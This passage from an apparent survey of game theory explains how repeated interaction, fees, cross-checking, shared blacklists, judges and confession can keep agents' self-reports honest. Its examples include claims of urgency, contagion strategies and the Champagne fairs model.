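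The fee for claiming urgency is the same whether the claim is true or false, so nobody has to detect a lie. In the numerical example, the baseline needs a detection probability of at least 0.22, while this arrangement would work with no detection at all. It also wastes less, because a fee moves value from one player to another, whereas a false alarm in the baseline destroys the value of an honest agent's good standing.

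The results are strongest for independent private values, where each player's payoff depends on its own private facts but not on other players', and knowing one player's facts does not help predict another's. In this case, as players become very patient, truthful equilibria can achieve every payoff that any equilibrium can, except the harshest punishments. If actions do not affect how private facts change, the achievable payoffs do not depend on how long those facts persist, provided they eventually change. Statistical tests like Escobar and Toikka's are then unnecessary.

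Punishments are an exception because they can depend on secrecy. In an example from Hörner and colleagues, player 2 earns 1 by correctly guessing which of two actions player 1 will take and loses 1 by guessing wrong. Player 1 prefers one action in half of all periods and the other in the rest, and only player 1 knows which it currently prefers. If player 1 takes its preferred action without reporting it, player 2 earns 0 on average, but if player 1 truthfully reports its preference first, player 2 guesses right every time and earns 1.

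Player 1 could stay unpredictable by sometimes taking the action it dislikes. It would need compensation for doing so, but it could then collect that compensation by misreporting its preference and taking the action it likes. The published version, Hörner, Takahashi and Vieille (2015), therefore lets players withhold information during phases that resemble punishment, which restores the full range of equilibrium payoffs.

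### Checking one report against another

Comparing reports can also deter lying when several agents observe the same fact. Suppose two delivery agents each observe traffic on the same road, their honest observations match 80% of the time, and each pays a fee if their reports differ. If one agent is honest, the other pays with probability 0.2 when honest and 0.8 when lying. Lying raises the probability of paying by 0.6, so a fee of 2/0.6, or about 3.3, deters a lie that gains 2.

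Ending trust after a single mismatch would be less effective. In the baseline's terms, e would be 0.2 and q would be 0.8, just short of the 0.82 that the example requires. The evidence is accurate enough to support honesty but too noisy for a penalty this severe.

Hörner and colleagues prove that if private facts are correlated in this way, and the correlation is informative enough, truthful equilibria can achieve every feasible payoff above each player's punishment level. A mismatch between two agents does not reveal which of them lied, though a third agent on the same road would help. Their conditions therefore require that the evidence distinguish one player's lies from another's. The players can then shift value from the suspect to someone else without wasting it.

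Evidence can also arrive later. In another of their examples, one player privately knows how many periods remain until an event that the other will observe. The second player has only two possible observations each period but can verify every report by waiting, just as a customer can check a promised delivery date when the parcel arrives.

Cross-checking works only if the other reports are honest. Two agents who always report heavy traffic never disagree, and neither gains by changing its reports while the other does not. The simple fee therefore supports coordinated lying as well as honest reporting.

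The theory is least reassuring when the listener's payoff depends on a fact that only the speaker knows and that is correlated with nothing else. Hörner and colleagues call this "an ominous combination", and one of their examples has no truthful equilibrium because the opponent would use the informed player's report against it. Claims of urgency to a well-meaning listener have the same structure but involve much less conflict. Chiara Margaria and Alex Smolin proved in 2018 that, in a lasting relationship between one speaker and one listener, patience can support almost any reasonable outcome even if the speaker always wants the same response.

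### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

The baseline punishment also hurts the listener. In the priority-lane example, a well-meaning listener earns 4.5 on average when it trusts an honest speaker and 4 when it ignores everything the speaker says. After a lie, both could do better by agreeing to start again, so the punishment does little to deter a speaker who expects this.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study repeated advice between two players who can renegotiate in this way. They call the baseline strategy "fool me once, shame on you" and confirm that it is an equilibrium. They then also require that an equilibrium never lead the players into a situation where both would rather do what it prescribes for some other situation. Permanent babbling after a lie fails this requirement because both players prefer the honest phase.

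In one of their examples, a salesperson knows whether a product is good and earns 1 from every sale. Two products in three are bad. The customer earns 1 for buying a good product or refusing a bad one, and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the customer never buys and earns 2/3 on average. If the salesperson is always honest and the customer buys only when told the product is good, the customer earns 1 and the salesperson averages 1/3. No punishment can sustain this outcome if the two can renegotiate. The customer would agree to carry out a punishment only if doing so still earned them 1, and they can earn 1 only by continuing to trust an honest salesperson.

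The efficient outcomes that are renegotiation-proof give the customer a payoff between 2/3 and 5/6. Near the upper end, the salesperson still always tells the truth, but the customer knowingly buys about a quarter of the bad products, which raises the salesperson's income to 1/2. After a lie, the customer refuses to buy anything about half the time and otherwise follows honest advice. This also gives the customer about 5/6, so the customer has no reason to end the punishment early. A salesperson who lied at every opportunity during the punishment would earn no more than 1/2.

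The listener thus gives up part of the benefit of the information to keep receiving it. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that some such loss is unavoidable in a wide class of games. Their model otherwise favors honesty, because lies are always discovered. They assume that players observe each other's full strategies, and argue that seeing the actual fact, message and action after each round would be enough.

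### Paying for inspection

Detecting lies usually takes resources. In Lukyanov (2025), *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, a receiver decides each period whether to trust a sender or pay to check its conduct, and a detected deception ends the relationship. The sender is indifferent between honesty and deception when the immediate gain from deceiving equals the discount factor times the probability of a check times the gain from passing it. This is the baseline condition with q replaced by the probability of inspection. The required probability is lower when the sender is more patient and higher when deception offers a larger immediate gain.

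However, the model does have persistent types. The sender may be a type that is always honest, the receiver may be a type that always checks, and each learns about the other over time. Inspections therefore become rarer as the sender passes more of them. If everyone knew that all senders had the same motives, the receiver would learn nothing from a passed inspection and would have to keep inspecting at the same rate forever.

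If the threat of inspection keeps every sender honest, each inspection wastes money, and a receiver who thinks only of the current period will skip it. Senders who expect this will lie. So either some lying must remain to make inspection worthwhile, or someone must punish receivers who fail to inspect. Such punishment is possible if inspections are public, as in Lukyanov's model.

### What random matching takes away

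All these arrangements rely on either a fixed partner or a public record. If agents meet at random in a population of N and only the victim of a lie stops trusting the liar, the future loss from lying is divided by N − 1, as it was for defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The baseline condition becomes δqv/((1 − δ)(N − 1)) ≥ g. With the earlier numbers, this condition holds only if the population has five or fewer members, even when every lie is detected.

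Quotas do even worse, because a stranger who sees one report cannot tell how often the agent makes the same claim. Suppose that half of all tasks are urgent and an agent claims urgency 60% of the time. A standard test that detects such an agent 90% of the time, and wrongly flags an honest one 5% of the time, needs about 210 reports. A public record of the agent's claims would contain enough reports once the agent had reported in 210 periods. In a population of 1,000, a partner who relied only on its own meetings with the agent would need about 210,000 periods.

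Hörner and colleagues extend their theorem to partners who each interact only once, provided that the public history is preserved and these partners can see it. The history doesn't have to show whether past claims were true. A quota or a fee requires only a log of what agents claimed and how others responded, which a platform could keep automatically, whereas the baseline needs somebody to discover lies and report them.

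An agent can also carry a summary of its record as a balance of credits. Under karma, the artificial currency from the experiment described earlier, an agent that gives way earns credits to spend when its own need is greater, so a stranger can rely on the balance without knowing the agent's history. But even a truthful bid in karma reveals the urgency of a task less exactly than a truthful claim would. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) points out that a credit's value to an agent depends on its balance and expected future needs as well as its present urgency. The agent must also be unable to forge its balance. Without such a record, punishment depends on how far news of a lie travels from one meeting to the next.

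## Theory: how word of a lie spreads among strangers

News of a defection can spread among strangers who never talk, because a victim can respond by defecting against whoever they meet next. Theorists have studied this mainly in the prisoner's dilemma. *Lecture 16* (Pei 2023), a set of slides on community enforcement, uses the following payoffs for the game, with the row player's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
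|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −l, 1 + g |
| Defect | 1 + g, −l | 0, 0 |

As before, g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are positive, so defecting yields a higher payoff in a single meeting, whatever the partner does.

Self-reports fit this table if both agents in a meeting make a claim and each acts on what the other says. Cooperating then means telling the truth and defecting means lying. Two honest agents both benefit, a liar gains even more at an honest partner's expense, and two liars get nothing from each other.

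The theory fits lying only loosely, for two reasons. First, as noted earlier, lies are harder to detect than defections. Second, in many meetings, such as the one at the priority lane, only one agent makes a claim. The other decides whether to believe it and has no opportunity to cheat.

### Contagion

Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that players can cooperate even if they know only what happened in their own meetings. They follow the contagion strategy, cooperating until they meet a defection and then defecting forever. If one player cheats, its victim defects against its next partner, and so does the cheater if it continues. Those partners then start defecting too. The number of defectors roughly doubles each period until defectors start meeting one another, and the original cheater soon meets them too.

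The calculation is simple with four players. After the first defection, the cheater and its victim both defect. With probability 2/3, the cheater's next partner is still cooperating. The cheater then gets 1 + g, but from the following period everyone defects and it earns nothing more. With probability 1/3 it meets its victim again, earns 0 and faces the same prospects one period later. Those prospects are worth 2(1 + g)/(3 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

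1/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 + g)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

For g = 1, this requires a discount factor δ of about 0.69. The required δ would be 0.5 if everyone saw the defection and 0.75 if only the victim retaliated.

Contagion makes a much bigger difference in large populations. Among 10,000 players, about half are defecting after 13 periods and nearly all after 17. If δ is 0.99, a rough calculation that ignores chance variation in the matching suggests that this deters gains of up to about 7. Retaliation by the victim alone would deter gains of only up to 0.01, while punishment by everyone would deter gains of up to 99, as calculated earlier.

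This argument doesn't require agents to have types. Victims can't recognise the cheater and have no reason to think it differs from anyone else. They respond to learning that cooperation has begun to collapse.

A victim may, however, do better by not joining in immediately. After a defection in the first period, the victim knows that hardly anyone else is defecting yet. If it keeps cooperating for a while, it slows the collapse and keeps benefiting from those who still cooperate. In the four-player example with g = 0.1, a very patient victim gains by cooperating once more before it defects if l is below about 0.53. Kandori's strategies are therefore credible only if l is large enough, and Pei notes that the required l becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

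Glenn Ellison solved this problem in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) by making the punishment milder. After each period, a public random draw determines whether there is an amnesty, which returns all players to cooperation. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that a player who has seen only cooperation is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once someone else is defecting, one more defector makes less difference, because some of the players they would lead to defect would have done so anyway. This weakens a victim's only reason to cooperate, so the victim strictly prefers to defect. With four players, g = 1 and δ = 0.99, the required chance of an amnesty is about 31% per period.

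Ellison also showed how to do without the public draw. The players divide the periods among several separate games and, in each game, ignore what happened in the others. With 37 games, the first takes place in periods 1, 38, 75 and so on. A player with a discount factor of 0.99 then treats each game as if δ were 0.99³⁷, or about 0.69, which is close to the value at which players are indifferent in the four-player example.

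Forgiveness also lets these strategies tolerate the rare mistakes mentioned earlier. Self-reports are likely to produce far more mistakes. If 10,000 agents each make one honest claim per period and listeners mistake 5% of them for lies, about 500 new collapses begin every period.

### When punishing is costly

Contagion spreads in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is profitable in itself, whereas refusing to believe someone usually isn't. In Pei's example, a buyer earns 1 by trusting a seller who works hard, loses 1 by trusting one who shirks, and gets 0 by walking away. A buyer who has met one shirking seller still expects almost all the others to work hard, and so has no reason to walk away from the next one.

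The listener at the priority lane is in the same position. Given the payoffs described earlier, it will start ignoring strangers only if it thinks more than a third of them lie, and a single lie gives it no reason to think so.

Deb and González-Díaz (2019) extended contagion to games of this kind. In Pei's account of their construction, sellers first work hard for a long time and buyers trust them. In a second phase, all sellers shirk openly, but the convention still requires buyers to trust them. After that, sellers work hard and buyers trust them permanently. A buyer who is cheated in the first phase waits until the second to refuse to buy. Refusing is profitable then because every seller is shirking. The buyer also assumes that the cheating began in the first period and has already reached many others. These refusals alert other sellers, and the collapse spreads.

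For self-reports, this would mean a scheduled period of lying in which listeners must believe every lie. The theorem shows that such a convention can be an equilibrium if the population is large and its members are patient enough, but real agents seem unlikely to arrive at it.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2019) proves the most general result, a folk theorem for anonymous players in almost any two-player game, without records, conversation or public random draws. A folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them.

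The players communicate through their actions. To send one bit, a designated sender takes action A for many periods and then action B for equally many, or B first and then A. Everyone else takes B throughout. A receiver who sees any other pattern treats the message as an error, and errors lead to punishment for all, so nobody gains by garbling a message. The players regularly use this code to compare what they saw in one randomly chosen period.

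Counting the other players' reports then exposes a cheater. Since players meet in pairs, the number who cooperated with a cooperator is always even. If everyone except one player reports what happened, and an odd number of them say they cooperated with a cooperator, the remaining player must have done so too. Similar counts for the other actions reveal what that player did in every case.

Players in this equilibrium have no types, and truthful reports of past events help sustain it. Deb and colleagues present it as a benchmark and say it is much too complicated to describe real behaviour. The result also takes the population as fixed and then makes players as patient as necessary. Wolitzky (2024) says in *Lecture 8* that the discount factor must be extremely high.

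### A few players who always defect

Ellison noted that contagion would fail if even one player were "crazy" and always defected. In the population of 10,000, such a player would end cooperation within about 17 periods. An amnesty would not help for long, because that player would defect again in the next period.

The impossibility result mentioned earlier, from Sugaya and Wolitzky's *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), also rules out cleverer strategies. Suppose each of 10,000 players has a 1% chance of being a bad type. The expected number of bad types is 100, but 99 and 101 are almost as likely. If an ordinary player always defects when there are 100 bad types, the others see exactly what they would have seen with 101. The player will suffer for it only if the community responds much more harshly to 101 defectors than to 100. The response can't get much harsher with every additional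 defector, so one player's defection is unlikely to trigger a much harsher response.

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure this with a quantity Δ. If bad types occur independently, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of bad types among the other players, which is about 0.04 here. Pei (2023) breaks the proof into two steps in *Lecture 17*. First, bad types can earn at most Δ more than ordinary players, because otherwise ordinary players would imitate them. Second, bad types earn more than ordinary players whenever ordinary players cooperate. Ordinary players therefore cannot cooperate often.

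With g = l = 1, the bound allows ordinary players to cooperate in at most 4Δ, or 16%, of periods. In a population of a million, again with 1% bad types, the limit is 1.6%. Greater patience doesn't raise either limit. The bound depends mostly on the expected number of bad types rather than their share, so 100 bad types among a million players give almost the same bound as 100 among 10,000. If players expect only one bad type, Δ is about 0.37, so 4Δ exceeds 1 and the bound rules nothing out in this example.

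The theorem needs some uncertainty about the number of bad types. If everyone knew the number was even, for instance, one extra defector would be detectable, and the argument would fail. The theorem holds even if everyone sees every action, because players who cannot tell whom they are facing cannot target the guilty. They can only punish everyone, and with 100 bad types they would have to do so constantly.

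### Recognising a partner is not enough

When players can identify each other, they can punish individuals. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) study players who recognise their partners and remember what each of them did. Every player again has a small, independent chance of being a bad type.

If each pair meets often, bad types do little damage because players can treat each relationship as a separate game and stop cooperating only with those who have cheated them. Whether meetings are frequent enough depends on (1 − δ)N, which measures the average wait before two players meet again relative to the length of time they care about. When it tends to zero, cooperation is possible without any communication.

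When it grows without bound, cooperation vanishes. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that the average payoff then falls to what players would get if everyone always defected. Bad types make collective punishment useless, and victims meet cheaters again too rarely to punish them effectively, so cooperation depends on third parties knowing who cheated.

Without conversation, players can learn about third parties only from how their partners act. Each action is either "cooperate" or "defect", so a meeting conveys one bit of information. Keeping track of N people takes on the order of N bits, and therefore N periods. With 10,000 players and a discount factor of 0.99, a payoff 10,000 periods away is weighted by about 10⁻⁴⁴.

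The proof makes this precise by bounding how much one person's type can influence what another person sees. The problem resembles one about voting. In a majority vote among N people, each voter has roughly a 1/√N chance of being decisive. With k separate yes-or-no outcomes, average influence is greatest when the voters are divided into k groups that each decide one outcome, which raises it to about √(k/N). A player observes two bits per period, its own action and its partner's. Over the roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods that matter to players, the influence of one person's conduct on another's observations therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√((1 − δ)N).

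In the example, two players meet about once in 10,000 periods but care about only roughly the next 100, so (1 − δ)N is 100. That ratio is large, but the theorem describes a limit and gives no threshold at which cooperation stops. If one player in ten is a bad type and g = l = 1, the inequality in the proof still allows ordinary players to cooperate in up to 80% of periods. With a million equally patient players, (1 − δ)N is 10,000 and the maximum is 8%.

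### Shared blacklists

Sugaya and Wolitzky then let partners talk before they act. Each player keeps a blacklist of those it believes have defected against an ordinary player. When two players meet, they exchange lists, add any new names, and cooperate unless their partner is listed. With these strategies, cooperation is possible whenever (1 − δ) log N tends to zero. In the population of 10,000, this quantity is 0.01 × 9.2, or about 0.09, whereas the corresponding quantity without talk was 100.

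The logarithm appears because the number of players who have heard a rumour grows by doubling, as in contagion. After 13 or 14 doublings, it could grow from one to 10,000. Cheaters will not pass on news about themselves, but this hardly slows the spread. In an appendix to the published version of *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) prove that the probability that someone still has not heard after a multiple of log₂ N periods falls exponentially as that multiple increases.

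News of a defection reaches everyone in a time proportional to log N, whether it spreads by talk or by contagion. The advantage of talk is that a blacklist identifies the cheater, so people can punish that person and continue to cooperate with everyone else. Under contagion, they learn only that someone has defected.

This requires detailed messages. A blacklist for 10,000 players takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which a computer can send easily but is far too much for people to pass on in conversation. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that when partners meet rarely, cooperation again disappears unless the number of possible messages grows exponentially with the population. The speed at which news spreads by talk is also limited. At most 2ᵗ players can have heard of a defection after t periods, so if (1 − δ) log N grows without bound, everyone always defects.

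Ahn and Suominen's earlier word-of-mouth model has the same advantage over contagion, because its buyers shun only the sellers they know to have cheated. As the market grows, each buyer can watch a smaller share of it and still keep sellers honest. If watching costs money, however, not every seller can be honest in equilibrium, because buyers would then stop watching, just as receivers skip costly inspections when every sender is honest.

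### From an approximate to an exact equilibrium

The blacklist strategies form only an approximate equilibrium. In a large population of patient players, some can gain by abandoning them, but no more than a tiny amount.

One reason is that the simple rule also blacklists players who punish a listed partner, because punishing means defecting against an ordinary player. The community can easily fix this by listing only players who defect against someone who cooperated.

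The other problem arises in the unlikely event that almost everyone is a bad type. Suppose a player has met or heard of so many defectors that it believes only one other ordinary player remains. The two will meet only about once in N − 1 periods, so each is better off defecting when they do, even though neither is on a blacklist. If the rules allowed defection in such cases, players would have to guess whether their partners also believed that few ordinary players were left, and whether their partners thought that they believed it. Cooperation could then break down even when nobody considered such a population likely.

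The exact equilibrium avoids this by making cooperation depend on what the players learn together. All ordinary players cooperate in the first period, and bad types reveal themselves by defecting. In later periods, the players pool their observations and cooperate only once they have learned that a large enough fraction of the population cooperated in the first period. A player who fails to learn this may defect without penalty, because the others can later work out what it knew and confirm that it had reason to defect.

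That works only if the reports are honest, and three features of the construction make them so. First, every action has two witnesses, the player who took it and the partner who faced it, so neither can change the shared account alone. Second, each piece of news carries the names of those who passed it on, and players judge Carol's conduct using only news that did not pass through her. Third, a player's future payoff does not depend on whether its reports get someone else rewarded or punished, so it has nothing to gain by lying about others.

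Sugaya and Wolitzky caution against reading these strategies as a literal description of behaviour. They regard the blacklists as realistic, and the exact equilibrium as proof that cooperation is possible in their model even though people need a reason to communicate honestly. But people who are merely indifferent between lying and telling the truth have only a weak reason to be truthful, and it may not be enough if passing on news takes effort or invites retaliation.

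### Seeing only what a partner did before

Many reputation systems show strangers what a partner did in past interactions but not what the other party was doing at the time. A past defection is then ambiguous, since it could have been an attempt to cheat or a justified punishment.

According to Celiktemur (2011), Satoru Takahashi's 2010 paper shows that information of this kind can support cooperation in a population so large that no individual affects the whole, if everyone is known to be an ordinary player. Takahashi used belief-free equilibria, in which players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so their beliefs about their partner's history don't matter.

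For example, suppose that g = l = 1 and δ = 0.9. Defecting raises a player's payoff today by 1 whatever the partner does, and facing a defector instead of a cooperator tomorrow lowers that day's payoff by 2. Suppose also that players cooperate with anyone who cooperated in the previous period and defect with probability 0.56 against anyone who did not, without judging whether the past defection was justified. Defecting today then reduces a player's expected discounted payoff tomorrow by 0.9 × 0.56 × 2, or about 1. This offsets the gain, so players are indifferent and willing to follow the rule.

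The weakness is that players are indifferent between their actions. In his lecture, Wolitzky points out that if players' tastes varied slightly from one period to the next, one would expect those tastes, rather than information that has no bearing on their payoffs, to decide what they do when they are otherwise indifferent.

Bad types also disturb this balance, because a past defection becomes evidence that the partner will defect again. Sugaya and Wolitzky contrast Takahashi's result with a 2018 paper by Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin, which adds such types. The outcome then depends on whether a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator or against a defector.

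If g is greater than l, players are most tempted to defect against partners with clean records, who are likely to cooperate, and least tempted to defect against partners with bad ones. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation is then impossible. If l is greater than g, the presence of bad types helps sustain cooperation. A partner with a bad record may well be a bad type, so players prefer to defect against that partner, and punishment no longer relies on indifference. Reputation then works partly through beliefs about persistent types.

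Lying probably belongs to the unfavourable case. A liar gains from a false claim of urgency only if the listener believes it, so liars gain most from trusting partners and little or nothing from those who ignore them.

Better records remove much of the difficulty. Clark and colleagues prove that a population can sustain any action that gives players more than their punishment payoff if a player's record can depend on what both partners did. Fewer outcomes are possible if the record can depend only on the player's own actions. Kandori earlier proved a folk theorem for players who carry a label, such as a licence or a membership, that the community updates by a fixed rule. Ahn and Suominen observe that maintaining such labels in a large population requires an efficient institution like a credit bureau.

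### From defections to lies

These theorems include results about honest reporting, but the reports concern past actions. In the exact blacklist equilibrium, players truthfully report whom they met, what they did and what their partner did, and they pass on what others have told them. The equilibrium holds even though some players are bad types and nobody is committed to telling the truth.

A claim about a new private fact has no second witness. Deb and colleagues' counting argument doesn't help either, since it can recover what a player did but not what the player knew.

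If victims sometimes discover lies, adding a blacklist to the baseline model gives a rough idea of what gossip could achieve. Suppose again that a lie gains 2 and that trust is worth 1 per period. With 10,000 agents and δ = 0.99, a public record would deter lying if the detection probability q were at least 0.020. With shared blacklists, a detected liar would keep finding trusting partners for about 12 periods, and the required q would rise only to about 0.023. Word of mouth would therefore be nearly as good as a public record for detected lies. This is a calculation rather than a theorem, and it assumes that no honest agent is mistaken for a liar.

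False alarms would do much more damage. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, blacklists never expire and players always observe their partner's action correctly. If each agent made one report per period and 5% of honest reports were mistaken for lies, nine out of ten honest agents would be blacklisted after 45 periods. Agents would need a way to get off the lists, which would weaken the penalty for lying. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open how their impossibility result would change if ordinary players sometimes defected by mistake and no one were a bad type.

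The negative result for anonymous players should carry over to lies more easily than the positive results. It requires only that a habitual liar earn more than an honest agent in the same circumstances, and that one more liar be hard to notice when the number of liars is already uncertain. When lies are detected imperfectly, an extra liar is even harder to notice. But the theorem covers a single population whose members all face the same choices, not meetings in which one side speaks and the other listens.

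Gossip might be more useful for enforcing quotas, which require only a count of claims. Two agents witness every claim, even when no one can check whether it is true. Instead of listing liars, agents could share how often each agent had claimed urgency. Counts up to 255 for 10,000 agents would take about 10,000 bytes. But the test described earlier needs about 210 reports, and with δ = 0.99 a payoff 210 periods away has a weight of only 0.12. No result in the papers by Sugaya and Wolitzky covers such a scheme.

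Their model also favourably assumes that bad types, who never cooperate, speak only to serve their own interests. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that the results would be harder to prove if bad types wanted to harm others, and that little is known about how well information-sharing systems withstand malicious reports. A blacklist that reaches 10,000 agents in a few dozen periods can spread false accusations as fast as true ones.

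## Theory: whether agents will report misconduct, including their own

When one agent lies to another, often only the two of them know what happened. *Lies and slander* (Annen, 2011) studies truth-telling in repeated matching games where outsiders cannot see how partners treat each other. A guilty agent may deny what it did, and an agent may accuse an innocent partner.

No simple rule for disputed accusations gives both the accuser and the accused a reason to be truthful. If the community always believes the accuser, any agent can ruin a partner without harming itself. If it always believes the accused, cheaters deny everything. Punishing both parties removes the incentive to accuse falsely, but a genuine victim then does better to keep quiet.

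### A judge whom traders pay

One solution is to give someone the job of finding out the truth. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) base their model's record-keeper on the private judges who, they say, settled disputes between merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) argues that the fairs had no private judges and relied on public institutions, including a dedicated court, but the model's logic doesn't depend on which account is right.

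In the model, no two traders ever meet twice, and traders cannot see how their partners behaved before. Two honest traders earn 1 each, while a trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1. Without a judge, everyone always cheats. With a judge, each meeting has five steps:

1. Each trader can pay the judge a fee Q to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
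3. A trader who paid the fee can complain, at a further cost C.
4. The judge establishes what happened and, if an honest trader was cheated, orders the cheater to pay damages J.
5. The cheater pays or refuses. Nobody can force payment, but the judge keeps a permanent record of unpaid judgments.

Traders deal honestly only if both have paid the fee and neither has an unpaid judgment. A cheater who refuses to pay therefore loses all future trade, which is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). Let f(J) be the cost to the cheater of paying J, which may exceed J because transferring wealth is expensive. Milgrom and colleagues prove that this behaviour is an equilibrium exactly when

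(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The damages must cancel the gain from cheating and cover the victim's cost of complaining, but they can't be so high that the cheater would rather stop trading than pay. In the most demanding of the paper's numerical examples, cheating yields 7 instead of 1, the fee is 1/3, a complaint costs 3, half of any payment is lost in transfer, and δ is 0.9. Damages of 6 just meet all three conditions, because 6 equals both the gain from cheating and the value of future trade, and the victim receives 3, which equals the cost of complaining.

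The arrangement gives traders a selfish reason to do things that benefit everyone. Victims complain because they expect damages. Traders pay for information because they cannot complain otherwise, and because partners would cheat those who haven't paid. Since nobody cheats in equilibrium, the fee is traders' only cost.

All this assumes the judge always discovers the truth. If the judge could prove cheating only half the time, the damages in the example would have to double, both to deter cheaters and to make complaining worthwhile. Cheaters would then pay only if δ were at least 0.95, up from 0.9. No level of damages would work for a claim of urgency that nobody can check.

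### Threatening a bad report

A record-keeper can also abuse its position. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to report a non-existent unpaid judgment if the trader refuses. They assume that the judge will carry out the threat and that the trader cannot tell others about it.

Honest record-keeping can still be an equilibrium if traders expect a judge who has extracted one bribe to keep demanding more. Paying then buys only one more chance to trade, and the trader would use it to cheat and leave. A trader who refuses misses one period of trade and keeps the rest. The judge loses a fee and gains nothing, so it has no reason to make the threat. Refusing is the better choice for the trader, however small the bribe, if

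α − Q ≤ δ(1 − Q)/(1 − δ).

The example above narrowly fails this test, since the left side is 6.7 and the right side is 6. It would pass if δ were about 0.91. Milgrom and colleagues expect more trouble from bribes that traders offer willingly. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat the next partner, and share the proceeds.

Ordinary partners can make similar threats wherever a community acts on unsupported accusations. In the baseline model with δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 9 to an honest agent, so the agent would pay almost that much to stop a partner from falsely accusing it. If accusations are free, the partner loses nothing by carrying out the threat. A cheater can also silence its victim by threatening to answer any complaint with a counter-accusation. These threats are much weaker when a judge investigates complaints, because a false complaint then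 costs C and achieves nothing.

### Why a victim might keep quiet

Even a victim who risks no retaliation and has proof may prefer to hide what happened. *Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows this with three players, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets repeatedly at random times, and only the two who meet see what happens. At each meeting, both choose how much effort to make. An effort of *a* costs a player *a*² and gives the partner *a* + *a*². If both make this effort, each gains *a*, but a player who shirks while the other works gains an extra *a*².

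Suppose players discount the future so that all later meetings of one pair are together worth two meetings today. If Ann risks only her relationship with Bob when she cheats him, she will work at effort *a* as long as *a*² ≤ 2*a*, so the most effort the pair can sustain is 2. If Carol also shuns Ann immediately and permanently, the maximum rises to 4. If Carol has to hear about the cheating from Bob, Ann may meet her first and cheat her too, which lowers the maximum to about 2.6.

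But Bob will not tell Carol. Suppose Ann has cheated him and he then meets Carol, who doesn't know. If he tells her, both will shun Ann forever. Bob and Carol will then have only their own relationship to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 2, which is worth 6 to Bob in total. If he says nothing, Carol will make an effort of 2.6, and he can shirk and gain 2.6 + 2.6², or about 9.2. Bob tells the truth only if the usual effort is at most 2, which he and Ann could sustain without Carol's help.

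Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism never gives any player more than separate two-person relationships would. Their proof uses a case in which everyone except a player's current partner has recently cheated that player. The player has only one relationship left to lose, and would exploit a partner who didn't know that. Such a history may be very unlikely, but the simple shared blacklists were only an approximate equilibrium because of a similar case, in which a player believes that hardly anyone honest remains. The theorem also holds patience fixed, whereas the results on blacklists describe what happens as players become more patient.

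Forgiveness gives Bob a reason to speak. If the community will eventually readmit Ann, he can look forward to working with her again, but if he cheats Carol in the meantime, he may still be an outcast when Ann returns. Ali and Miller show that when players meet as often as in the example, four are enough for temporary ostracism to do strictly better than permanent ostracism. Their proof shows only that some improvement is possible, and it may be small.

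In their construction, a separate random signal determines when each guilty player is forgiven. If all guilty players were forgiven at once, as in Ellison's amnesty, Bob would regain his standing at the same time as Ann regardless of what he had done to Carol, and the construction would be no better than two-person enforcement.

Ali and Miller assume that players can conceal past meetings but cannot invent them, so slander is impossible. Allowing unsupported claims would only give victims more ways to deceive, so the negative result would still hold. The positive result, however, needs some hard evidence. In their equilibrium, only the first victim spreads the news, so a guilty player who could invent an earlier victim might persuade the real first victim to stay silent.

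Even with rewards for informers, permanent ostracism in symmetric games can't let a player earn more from a partner than in the best arrangement the two could enforce alone. Publishing the times of meetings works better. If everyone knows that Ann and Bob met and that both could prove what happened, their silence looks suspicious, so they have to reveal the details. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could sign and time-stamp a statement before each meeting and send it to a public repository. But if the only thing anyone can prove is that they met, Ann and Bob will both falsely say that they cooperated.

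### Confession

Ann and Bob might also have to announce publicly and simultaneously what happened. If Ann cheated, neither gains by hiding it when the other is going to reveal it, so telling the truth is an equilibrium, though both would prefer to keep the episode hidden. Ali and Miller note that this equilibrium breaks down if revealing evidence is even slightly burdensome or if one of them speaks first.

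Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, presents a general result that relies on confessions of this kind. The players have fixed positions in a network, and each player's payoff depends on its own action and its neighbours' actions. A player whose payoff changes unexpectedly knows that some neighbour has deviated from the agreed behaviour, but may not know which one. All players can send public messages.

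Each period, every player announces a list of players it says are innocent. A player who noticed nothing wrong lists itself and its neighbours. One who detected a deviation lists everyone except its neighbours, and one who deviated is supposed to confess by listing everyone but itself. In most cases, the community clears anyone who appears on at least two lists. The table applies these rules to five players in a circle after player 1 deviated.

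| Player | What it knows | Players it lists as innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It deviated | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | A neighbour deviated | 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | Nothing | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | Nothing | 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | A neighbour deviated | 2, 3, 5 |

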